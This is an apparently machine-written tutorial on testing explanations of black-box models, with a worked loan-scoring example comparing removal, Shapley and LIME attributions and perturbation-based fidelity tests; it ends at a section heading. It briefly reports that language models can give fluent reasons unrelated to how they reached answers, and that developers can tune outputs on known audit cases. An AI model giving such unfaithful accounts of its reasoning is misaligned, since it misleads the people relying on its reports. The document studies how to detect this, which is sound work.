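# Checking explanations of black-box models by perturbation and by comparison with independent attributions

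## What is being checked, and what an outsider can see

A bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans may refuse an applicant and tell her that her employment history is too short. She has her application form, the refusal and the stated reason, but she cannot tell from these whether the length of her employment affected the decision. The model is a black box to her because people outside the bank can observe its outputs but cannot see its code or weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

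Researchers have nonetheless found ways to test such reasons from outside. Most involve changing the input and watching the output, or working out a second explanation independently and comparing it with the one provided. The bank in this story is the provider, the party that runs the model and often supplies the explanation. The checker is whoever tests the explanation, which may be the applicant, a group of applicants who pool their letters, a researcher or an auditor.

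The provider of an explanation and the person who receives it may have different interests. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that uses a model to screen job applications and wants to look fair. Because the company controls both the model and the software that explains it, it can easily make the explanations look fairer, even if the law requires it to give reasons. An honest company's explanations can also be wrong, since most explanations simplify the model and any simplification can introduce errors.

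### Fidelity and plausibility

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define an explanation as the information that passes from the model to the user. This definition is broad and leaves open whether the information is correct. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it has fidelity.

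People easily mistake an explanation's usefulness for fidelity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because an odd-looking explanation is a good sign of a wrong answer. But every explanation is false, since the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers, so better decisions by users are not evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible explanation without fidelity may be the "worst-case scenario" for a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reason for the model's actual reason.

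So a checker can't measure fidelity by asking people whether an explanation looks right. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who knew the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Everyone else compares it with their own idea of how the decision should be made. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration assess heat maps, which colour the parts of a medical image that supposedly drove a diagnosis. They measure plausibility as the overlap between the coloured area and the lesion's true location, and for this reason treat fidelity to the model's internal mechanisms as a separate criterion. If the overlap is poor, the heat map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

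Checkers often hope to find an explanation that is implausible but accurate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was implausible but useful, because it seems to have accurately shown what the classifier relied on.

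Language models usually have the opposite problem, because they can easily produce fluent reasons that don't reflect how they reached their answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that training on human ratings may make a model's explanations more pleasing but less faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reported a user study in which reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and explanations written after the fact could all make it harder for people to notice a wrong answer. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer produced the least false trust. The study measured trust, so it provides little evidence about whether any of the explanations were faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can also give a wrong answer with an explanation that correctly reflects how it reached that answer.

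Fidelity comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, and the loss will matter for some possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard a strict yes-or-no standard as hopeless and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. The degree of fidelity also cannot be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the proxies can lead to different conclusions about fidelity.

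### The forms an explanation takes

The form of an explanation strongly affects what a checker can test, because some forms commit the provider to much more than others.

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, representing how much each feature contributed to a single output. If the bank tells an applicant that her income contributed 0.20 to her score, she still can't be sure how much income contributed to the next applicant's score.

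A rule with a stated scope applies beyond the single case being explained. "Applicants with a stable income and no past default get the loan" covers everyone who fits the description, and anybody can check who fits. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) treats several methods as giving rules of this kind. A decision tree explains a case by listing the conditions on the path to its leaf. Anchors, a method for explaining single predictions, gives ranges for some of the features within which the output should mostly stay the same. Highlighted words in a text can also serve as a rule, if they are taken to mean that any text with those words would get the same label.

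A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short formula or a small tree, that imitates the black-box model. Some surrogates imitate it everywhere, and others, called local surrogates, only near one input. A checker can compare a surrogate's outputs with the black-box model's case by case. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that the region in which a local surrogate should hold is sometimes left unstated, and then nobody can say whether a mismatch at some other input counts against it.

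Explanations in words are the least precise form. "Your employment history was too short" might mean that a longer history would have secured the loan, that the short history lowered the score by some amount, or merely that it appears on a list of things the bank disapproves of. The checker has to choose one reading before testing anything, and the provider can always reply that it meant another. A language model's own statement of why it gave an answer, called a self-explanation, is imprecise in the same way.

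Providers can also explain a decision by example. They may show an applicant the most similar past case or a counterfactual, which is a version of her own application with one or a few features changed, usually the nearest version that would have succeeded. This kind of counterfactual is about the easiest explanation to test, if the checker can submit it to the model.

### What the checker can reach

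The provider decides whether the checker can submit anything. Terms for degrees of access are used inconsistently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for the freedom to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs, "grey-box" for a partial view of the inner workings, and "white-box" for full access to the system, including the freedom to retrain it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys someone else's model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) mentions a usage in which an auditor has white-box access if they can see a classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability, even if they cannot see the weights. Because the terms vary, it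 is safer to list what the checker has access to.

| What the checker holds | Checks that become possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past inputs, decisions and explanations | Comparing cases, for instance whether applicants with the same explanation got the same decision | Any input that nobody happened to submit |
| Free queries that return a label | Changing a feature to see whether the decision flips | Effects too small to flip a decision |
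| Free queries that return a score | Measuring the size of each effect; computing attributions | How the model arrives at the score |
| Free queries that return text | Changing a fact in the question; counting answers over repeated runs | The probabilities behind the answer, unless the provider exposes them |
| Full access to the weights | All the query-based checks, plus a study of the model's internal activity | The training data and the provider's development decisions |

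A checker who has only the record is in the weakest position in the table, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this position the most realistic one where providers disclose as little as they can. In their set-up, the checker receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, and cannot choose the inputs. An applicant who wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed her decision therefore depends on the sample including someone with a different postcode who is otherwise like her.

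Unrestricted queries remove that obstacle. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should accept nothing less than the ability to query the system, and it reasonably contrasts software with people. To test a firm's human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a set of applications and watch them decide as they normally would, whereas the auditor can query software as often as they like. The paper's further claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is too strong. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about the tests can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The guarantee holds only if the auditor gets the same model as everyone else.

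The kind of answer also matters, because a checker often gets only text from a language model. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed the probabilities that closed models assign to their words. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exposed them for the first token of an answer (a token may be a word or part of one). The other closed services in the test either rejected the request or answered without usable probabilities. A checker without probabilities can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this takes more queries.

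Full access to a model helps a checker, though less decisively than one might expect. It lets the checker follow gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each part of the input, and look for traces of a concept in the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue strongly for such access but concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. They also say that an outsider can attribute a decision to input features only by modifying inputs and seeing how the outputs change, and that the results are frequently misleading. The rest of this section shows how these methods work and how two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

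### Three ways to compute an attribution from queries

Take a loan score with four yes/no features, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no: A (stable income), B (no past default), C (long employment) and D (a favoured postcode). The score is

f = 0.10 + 0.40·A·B + 0.25·D

Income and a clean record raise the score only in combination. The postcode raises it by itself, and length of employment has no effect, although the form asks for it. A checker with query access sees only the score for each application, not this formula. The applicant whose score needs explaining has all four features and scores 0.75.

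To find out what a feature contributes, the checker removes it. This kind of model needs a value for every feature, so the checker substitutes a replacement value, here 0. With all four features removed, the score is 0.10, which leaves a rise of 0.65 to explain. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods are based on simulated removal. The methods differ in what they substitute for a removed feature, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature.

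**Single-feature removal** is the simplest. The checker removes one feature, leaves the others alone and records the drop. If v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S keep their real values, and N is the set of all features, the attribution of feature i is

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without A the score falls from 0.75 to 0.35, and without B it also falls to 0.35. Without C it stays at 0.75, and without D it falls to 0.50. The attribution for (A, B, C, D) is therefore (0.40, 0.40, 0, 0.25). Computing it took five queries, one for the original application and one for each feature left out.

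These numbers add up to 1.05, more than the 0.65 available, because the method counts the full joint effect of income and record once for each. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If the model gave the 0.40 to anyone with a stable income *or* a clean record, this applicant could lose either one and keep the 0.40, so removing one feature at a time would assign zero to both. Covert and colleagues note the same risk for groups of correlated features, which may look unimportant individually but matter a great deal together.

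**Shapley values** deal with this by averaging. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on them. The checker starts with every feature removed, adds the features one at a time in some order, and notes how much the score rises at each step. Then the checker does the same for every other order and averages each feature's rises. With d features, the average is

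φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Four features can be added in 24 orders. In the 12 where A comes after B, adding A raises the score by 0.40; in the other 12, adding A doesn't change the score. A's average contribution is therefore 0.20, and by symmetry so is B's. Adding C never changes the score, and adding D always raises it by 0.25. The Shapley values are (0.20, 0.20, 0, 0.25), which add up to 0.65.

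Shapley values always add up to the rise in the model's score over its score with all features removed. Two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same value, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Shapley values are the only attribution with all these properties if we also require that the values for a sum of two models be the sums of the values for each. An exact calculation can take many queries, because it needs the score for every combination of present and absent features. There are 16 combinations for the loan model's four features, but more than a billion for a model with 30. In practice, people approximate the values by sampling some of the combinations.

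**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small surrogate around the case in question. It makes many copies of the input with random features removed, queries the model on each copy, and gives every copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. It then looks for the linear formula g that minimises the weighted squared error,

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where z runs over the copies and π(z) is the weight of a copy. The coefficients of g are the attribution. For texts the features are words, and for images they are patches that LIME greys out; the user also caps how many features may appear in the result. One of the original demonstrations used 5,000 copies to explain a single prediction, which is nothing on one's own laptop and possibly quite a lot on a service that charges per query.

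LIME's output depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. Suppose the checker fits all 16 versions of the loan application, without a cap. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, income and record get about 0.27 each and the postcode gets 0.25. If each removed feature reduces a copy's weight by only a fifth, income and record drop to 0.22 and the postcode comes first. The order switches when the reduction is two fifths, even though nothing about the bank has changed.

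Covert and colleagues explain this sensitivity by showing that the other two methods are special cases of LIME. If only the original and the copies with a single feature missing get weight, the fit reproduces single-feature removal, with 0.40 for A and B. A different weighting, which Lundberg and Lee worked out, reproduces the Shapley values, with 0.20. This weighting counts a copy with one feature left as much as a copy with one feature missing, so it doesn't measure closeness to the original. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and with them the surrogate may not match the model on the original input. In the halving case, the surrogate gives the applicant 0.71 where the model gives 0.75.

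### One score, three attributions

Suppose the provider supplies its own attribution, which hides the postcode by dividing D's 0.25 between income and record.

| Attribution | A: stable income | B: no past default | C: long employment | D: favoured postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
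| Concealing explanation | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The removal values and the Shapley values are both exact, but income and record rank first by removal, while the postcode ranks first by Shapley value. Removal measures what the applicant would lose if one feature were taken away and the rest stayed. Shapley values divide the whole rise among the features that produced it. Which ranking is right depends on which of these one wants to know. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that no attribution is free of assumptions. A checker who computes a reference attribution and objects that the provider's differs may have found only that the provider used another method.

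The concealing explanation is false by either standard, since removing the postcode lowers the model's output for the applicant by 0.25. Yet it looks the most plausible of the three, because people expect a lender to care about income and repayment record, and its values add up to 0.65 as they should, unlike the removal values. Later sections test all three attributions.

The replacement value is an assumption too. Suppose the refused applicant from the beginning has a stable income, a past default, short employment and an unfavoured postcode. She scores 0.10, the same as an application with every feature at 0, so with 0 as the replacement value, both removal and Shapley values attribute nothing to any of her features. That is correct but doesn't explain why she did worse than someone who got the loan, which is presumably what she wants to know. If the checker instead replaces her values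 with those of the applicant who scored 0.75, both methods attribute −0.40 to the past default, −0.25 to the postcode and nothing to her employment history, so under this model the reason in her letter was false.

All of this requires the bank to return a score. If it returns only yes or no, the result depends on the approval threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, approval depends only on income and a clean record, so an explanation that omits the postcode is accurate about the decisions, although it misstates the score. At 0.60, nobody gets a loan without a favoured postcode, and a single query that changes only the postcode exposes the omission.

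## Checking an explanation by changing the input

A checker with query access can use an attribution to predict how the model's output will change when the input changes. The concealing explanation from the loan example assigns 0.325 to a stable income, so an otherwise identical application without a stable income should score about 0.325 less. The checker can submit that application and compare the scores.

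In a perturbation test, the checker replaces the values of one or more features, submits the changed input to the model, and compares the change in the score with the change that the attribution implies. For several features, the implied change is normally the sum of their attributions. Suppose the checker removes both the applicant's income and her favoured postcode, again by setting them to 0. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.10, a drop of 0.65. The Shapley values imply a drop of 0.45, the concealing explanation implies 0.325, and the single-feature removal values imply 0.65, which matches the actual drop.

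Researchers have published many versions of this test. An overview by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes versions that perturb all features randomly, versions that zero features one at a time or in small groups, and versions that work through subsets of a fixed size. Some versions measure the gap by a correlation, others by a squared error. These choices can affect whether an explanation passes.

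### Deletion and insertion curves

The simplest versions use only how an explanation ranks the features. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two such tests for heat maps of images, to provide a measure that didn't depend on which parts of a picture people consider important.

In the deletion test, the checker replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score each time. A good ranking makes the score collapse early, so a small area under the curve is good. In the insertion test, the checker starts from an input with everything replaced and restores the features in the same order. The score should now rise early, and a large area is good. With equal steps the area is roughly the average height of the curve. If Tₖ stands for the k highest-ranked features, and v(S) is again the score when only the features in S keep their real values,

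Deletion = 1/(d + 1) · Σ v(N without Tₖ)

Insertion = 1/(d + 1) · Σ v(Tₖ)

where k runs from 0 to the number of features d. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both tests to models that output a quantity instead of a class, as the loan model does. It also recounts an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which covering about 4% of an image's pixels, in the order of the heat map, overturned the classification.

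The Shapley values rank the postcode first, then income and record. Deleting features in this order takes the loan score from 0.75 to 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.31. The removal values rank income and record first, so the score goes from 0.75 to 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.33. The concealing explanation ranks the same two features first, but employment and postcode tie at zero. Its average is 0.38 if the checker deletes employment before the postcode, and 0.33, the same as for the honest removal values, if the postcode is deleted before employment. A provider could get the better average by giving the postcode an attribution of 0.01 instead of zero, because the curves depend only on the order of the attributions.

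Sarpong and Commey describe a shorter pair of tests that use only the top few features. The first measures how far the score drops when the checker removes those features, and the second measures the drop when the checker removes everything else. In the loan example, the two tests rank the explanations differently. Removing postcode and income, the top two features by Shapley value, lowers the score by 0.65, while removing income and record, the top two in the concealing explanation, lowers it by 0.40, so the Shapley explanation does better on the first test. An application that keeps only income and record scores 0.50, against 0.35 for one that keeps only postcode and income, so the concealing explanation does better on the second.

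### Correlation and infidelity

To take account of sizes as well, the checker can remove many different sets of features and compare the implied drop with the actual one each time. Writing R for the set removed, one measure is the correlation

corr( Σ φᵢ for i in R , v(N) − v(N without R) )

over all the sets the checker tried. A correlation of 1 means that the actual drops rise in a straight line with the implied ones. It says nothing about scale, since an explanation that doubled every number would keep the same correlation.

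Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an expected squared error, which they call infidelity:

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here x is the input, I is the change the checker subtracts from it, and E is the average over the changes the checker chooses. The term I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results to give the implied drop. The rest of the formula is the actual drop. A lower score is better, and zero means that the implied and actual drops were equal for every change.

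In the loan example, every removed feature goes from 1 to 0, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. With other data, the checker has to know whether the attributions give the effect per unit of change, and so need multiplying by I, or already cover the whole change from the replacement value to the real one. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing attributions only with others of the same kind.

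Take single features first. The actual drops for (A, B, C, D) are 0.40, 0.40, 0 and 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.20 too low for income and for record, and right about the other two:

(0.20² + 0.20² + 0² + 0²) / 4 = 0.020

The concealing explanation is only 0.075 too low for income and record, but it misses the whole 0.25 for the postcode:

(0.075² + 0.075² + 0² + 0.25²) / 4 = 0.018

The false explanation scores better because its inflated values for income and record happen to be closer to the single-feature drops than the Shapley values are.

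If the checker now removes each of the 15 non-empty sets of features in turn, the Shapley values are 0.20 too low for the eight sets that contain exactly one of income and record, and exact for the other seven. Their infidelity is 8 × 0.20² / 15, or 0.021. The concealing explanation is wrong for 12 of the 15 sets, and its largest error, 0.325, occurs in the four sets that combine the postcode with just one of income and record. Its infidelity is 0.046, so the Shapley values now score better, which reverses the earlier result.

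| Measure | Removal values | Shapley values | Concealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Correlation, single features | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, all 15 sets | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Infidelity, single features | 0 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Infidelity, all 15 sets | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.046 |

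(The curves for the concealing explanation assume that employment goes before the postcode.)

The removal values are perfect on single features but nearly as bad as the concealing explanation on all 15 sets, because they double-count the joint effect of income and record. Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the checker removes one feature at a time, the removal values have the lowest possible infidelity. If the checker removes sets of features with the weights that Lundberg and Lee worked out, the Shapley values do. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which explanation scores best.

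The explanation with the lowest infidelity is also not always a desirable one. With equal weight on all 15 sets, the attribution that minimises infidelity for this applicant is (0.24, 0.24, 0.04, 0.29), with a score of 0.013. It assigns 0.04 to her long employment, which has no effect on the model's output, because minimising infidelity spreads the error from the interaction between income and record to features outside that interaction.

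Yeh and colleagues found some evidence that infidelity measures something useful. They trained two models on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one model relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the explanations which half a model had used. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation optimised for low infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three standard methods, all of which had higher infidelity. However, the test favoured the optimised explanation, because the perturbation used to optimise it removed exactly one half of the picture, and participants had to choose between those same halves.

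### A single targeted query

The concealing explanation assigns zero to the postcode, which implies that changing the postcode alone would not change the score. The checker can expose the concealment with one query. When the same application is submitted with only the postcode changed, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. This query was already among the four averaged to give 0.018, and the postcode accounts for 85% of the concealing explanation's squared error in that figure. Averaging hid this large error because the Shapley values had two moderate errors that added up to slightly more.

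A checker with a particular suspicion should test it directly and look at the individual result before computing any average. The obvious features to test first are protected characteristics and features that could stand in for them. An average over many perturbations is better suited to a checker who has no particular suspicion or wants to compare several explanation methods over thousands of cases.

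A targeted query is weaker evidence when the output doesn't change, because the model may use the postcode but rely on another feature when it is removed. The checker would have to repeat the query with other features removed too, especially those that carry similar information.

Some evaluations measure fidelity by checking whether the attributions add up to the full rise in the score. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy this condition pass automatically. The concealing explanation also passes, but the honest removal values fail.

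### The direction of the change

The loan example has only yes/no features, so removing a feature always changes it from 1 to 0. Replacing the value of a numerical feature can either raise or lower it. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary deletion tests handle this badly for attributions that describe the effect of small changes.

Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score for every open credit line, and the explanation correctly gives this feature a negative attribution. The applicant has two lines. The checker replaces this with the average, five, and the score falls. An ordinary deletion test treats a negative attribution as a forecast that removing the feature will raise the score, so it counts the correct explanation as wrong. Directed Prediction Change corrects for the two signs at each step:

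DPC = sign(aᵢ) · sign(change in xᵢ) · (change in score)

The attribution aᵢ is negative, the number of lines went up and the score went down, so the product is positive. A positive product means the score moved as the explanation implied. The checker changes the features in order from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and compares the two curves.

Iselborn and colleagues tried this on 4,744 settings of seven explanation methods, using credit records and photographs of skin lesions. For a linear credit model, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, yet it scored only marginally above random numbers on the ordinary test. On the directed version, it scored well ahead of the other methods. Infidelity depends on randomly drawn perturbations, and its results on the skin images still varied so much that it was hard to tell methods apart without large samples.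 The directed test involves no random draws. In the comparison, it used 40 model evaluations to infidelity's 640 and ran about ten times faster at the median.

It is less certain that the two measures capture the same property. With LIME left out, they agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 in the expected direction. Across hundreds of settings of LIME alone, they agreed strongly on one credit model and disagreed strongly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to infidelity, whose scores were very close together on the second model. They may be right, but we can't tell which measure is at fault without an independent standard of truth. They also acknowledge that their test works less well on images, where each step changes many pixels and the signs can conflict.

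The formula can fail to detect a feature that the explanation conceals. If the explanation gives the postcode an attribution of zero, the sign of that attribution is also zero, so the step that removes the postcode contributes nothing to the result, however far the score falls.

### Inputs the model never meets

All these tests share the weakness that the score may fall because the altered input is unusual, and not because the removed part mattered. Blacking out part of a photograph or deleting four words in five from a sentence produces an off-distribution input, unlike anything the model receives in real use.

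Petsiuk and colleagues noticed the problem when they designed their insertion and deletion curves. If the checker restores pixels on a plain grey canvas and the restored region happens to be oval, a classifier may report a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they kept the constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings, in which case blurring hasn't really removed the content.

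Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for one image classifier, with over 2,000 images, and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, using options such as zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The paper also proves that this happens even for linear models. For example, setting a feature with weight 2 and value 1 to zero moves a linear model's output by 2, while setting a feature with weight 1 and value 3 to zero moves it by 3. If the same amount of noise is added to each feature instead, the first moves the output twice as far as the second. Both orders of importance are correct, and they favour different attribution methods.

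Insertion looked more dependable, since its rankings stayed much the same across 11 replacements. But Picard and colleagues found that the rankings were stable because the test mostly measured how quickly each method restored a normal input. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the replacement, and methods earned 80% of their insertion score while the images were still heavily off-distribution. For most replacements, the model also confidently assigned a class to the starting image, even though the test had supposedly removed everything from it.

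One remedy is to use natural replacements, drawn from real cases. A checker could take another applicant's postcode instead of writing 0, or fill a gap in a sentence with words from other sentences. But natural replacements tend to leave information behind. Suppose 90% of applicants who otherwise resemble ours also have a favoured postcode. If the checker samples a replacement from them, nine draws in ten put the same value back, so the average drop is 0.025 instead of 0.25 and the test barely detects the model's reliance on postcodes. Picard and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. None of the existing replacements they tested, including software that paints in a realistic background, both removed the information and kept the image close to normal. The replacement they propose does better on both counts, but computing it requires access to the model's internal activity.

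Sampling can also make a check unfair. If a provider computed an attribution using 0 as the replacement value, the attribution predicts what happens for applications with 0 in that place. It will look wrong if the checker tests it with sampled values, even if the provider computed it honestly. The checker should therefore test it at least once with the provider's own replacement value, if the provider discloses it.

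The other remedy is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement and trust only a result that holds for all of them. Researchers with full access can also retrain or fine-tune the model on incomplete inputs, so that inputs with missing parts resemble its training data, but an outsider can't do this. The problem is small for the loan applicant, because an application that differs only in its postcode is still an ordinary application. Another advantage of targeted queries is that they often produce realistic inputs, whereas a deletion curve includes many that nobody would submit.

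### Comparison with random attributions

The concealing explanation's deletion score of 0.38 has to be compared with the scores of other deletion orders. A checker could delete the four features in 24 orders, and the average score over all of them is 0.36, so the concealing explanation does slightly worse than a random order does on average. It beats eight of the 24 orders, while the order from the Shapley values beats 16.

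This comparison with random attributions is the usual way to interpret scores that have no natural scale. It also offsets part of the off-distribution problem, because random attributions produce strange inputs too. But with four features it has little statistical power. The best possible order, which deletes income and then the postcode, ties with three others, so a random order does equally well one time in six. Inputs with many features, such as texts and images, allow much finer comparisons.

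Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, published in May, used random attributions to test the tests. They masked between 5% and 50% of each input, once starting with the features an explanation ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest, and computed the normalised gap between the two accuracy curves:

ABC = average over k of [ Acc(lowest k masked) − Acc(highest k masked) ] / [ Acc(original) − Acc(all masked) ]

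Acc is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly. A random ranking contains no information, so its gap should be zero, and any other value is a bias from the masking. Hsieh and colleagues compared three ways of masking on images, sound recordings and EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The first sets features to zero, and the second interpolates from neighbouring values. The third, their own method AIM, inserts values from an adversarial copy of the input, which is altered slightly in the way that most increases the model's error.

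The bias depended on the kind of data. For time windows in EEG recordings, random attributions got 0.126 with zero masking, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM. For images, zero masking gave about zero and interpolation 0.022. For spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time, interpolation was the worst, at 0.088. A checker therefore can't assume that one kind of masking is safe for all data.

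The image results also show why the test needs a control. With zero masking, removing the features that Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, ranked highest produced a normalised loss of accuracy of 0.762, while random attributions produced 0.763. The scores were nearly identical because zeroing any large part of an image hurts the classifier. Grad-CAM differed from a random ranking only when Hsieh and colleagues also masked the lowest-ranked features, which preserved far more accuracy under Grad-CAM's ranking.

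In all six types of data, AIM ranked a different method as most faithful than either zero masking or interpolation did. Its rankings were also the most consistent between the two masking orders in 30 of 48 configurations, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zero masking. Hsieh and colleagues rightly add that consistency doesn't prove a lack of bias. AIM computes its adversarial copies from the model's gradients, so it may favour explanations that also follow gradients, and a checker with only query access can't use it as it stands. The check with random attributions doesn't need gradients if the checker has labelled examples.

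For language models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built the random comparison into the test itself. Their framework, published in March, takes the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, keeps these, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

NSR = [ s(kept tokens) − s(empty input) ] / [ s(full input) − s(empty input) ]

where s is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a positive review. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left it is 72% confident, and with an empty input 50%, so NSR is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The test then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The share that the explanation beats is its win rate, and 50% is what one would expect from chance.

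The random sets need to be the same size as the explanation because keeping more text usually preserves more of the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar concern that existing scores for language models may penalise an attribution unfairly because the perturbation removes a different amount of information. It proposes correcting each score for the expected loss of information.

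Basu and Chakraborty say that beating 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%, would indicate strong faithfulness. Their own formula for the p-value, the probability of doing so well by chance, is more cautious:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

With four such sets, p is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A single explanation needs to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets to get below that threshold. Win rates averaged over hundreds of texts give much firmer evidence about an explanation method, but little about any one explanation.

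Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets of 500 examples each and on six other languages. The explanations came from the models' attention weights or from gradients. They either deleted tokens or replaced them with text from other examples, excluding words that would give away the answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement.

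Gaps of this size were rare. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median difference was 1.7 percentage points. Deletion gave the higher figure in two thirds of them, but for most models the order reversed on long film reviews, so neither method is reliably stricter. Win rates also depended on how many tokens were kept and how the prompt was worded. For GPT-2 on German texts, increasing the share of tokens kept from a tenth to a half raised the win rate of attention-based explanations from 47% to 67%. On the task about sentences, rewording the prompt raised the win rate of GPT-2's gradient-based explanations from 15% to 69%.

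The random control also revealed poor explanations that raw scores could not. In 18 of the 56 English configurations tested with deletion, the win rate was below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient gave weight to the word "a" but not to the adjectives, and it did worse than every random set. Basu and Chakraborty describe nearly a third of the configurations as worse than random, which is somewhat overstated because a few of the 18 are within about a point of 50% and only two are below 40%.

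They recommend reporting both kinds of replacement and treating agreement as strong evidence. On the same task about sentences, another model, Qwen 2.5, had nearly equal win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%, which is reassuring. They have little direct evidence for the rule, because they checked it on four film reviews with plainly bad explanations and a few configurations they already considered good. Two replacements can also share a flaw. Still, anyone who can query the model for scores can run the whole test without its weights, and a large gap between the two results is a clear warning against relying on either alone.

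## Checking that explanations are stable and consistent across cases

A checker can also compare explanations with each other, as well as testing them against the model's outputs, and some of these comparisons require only old decision letters. Papers use "stability", "robustness" and "consistency" loosely for three separate questions: whether the same input gets the same explanation on a second run, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and whether inputs with the same explanation get the same output. The first two concern stability and the third concerns consistency. A method can do well on one and badly on the others, and none of them measures fidelity directly.

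### The same input on a second run

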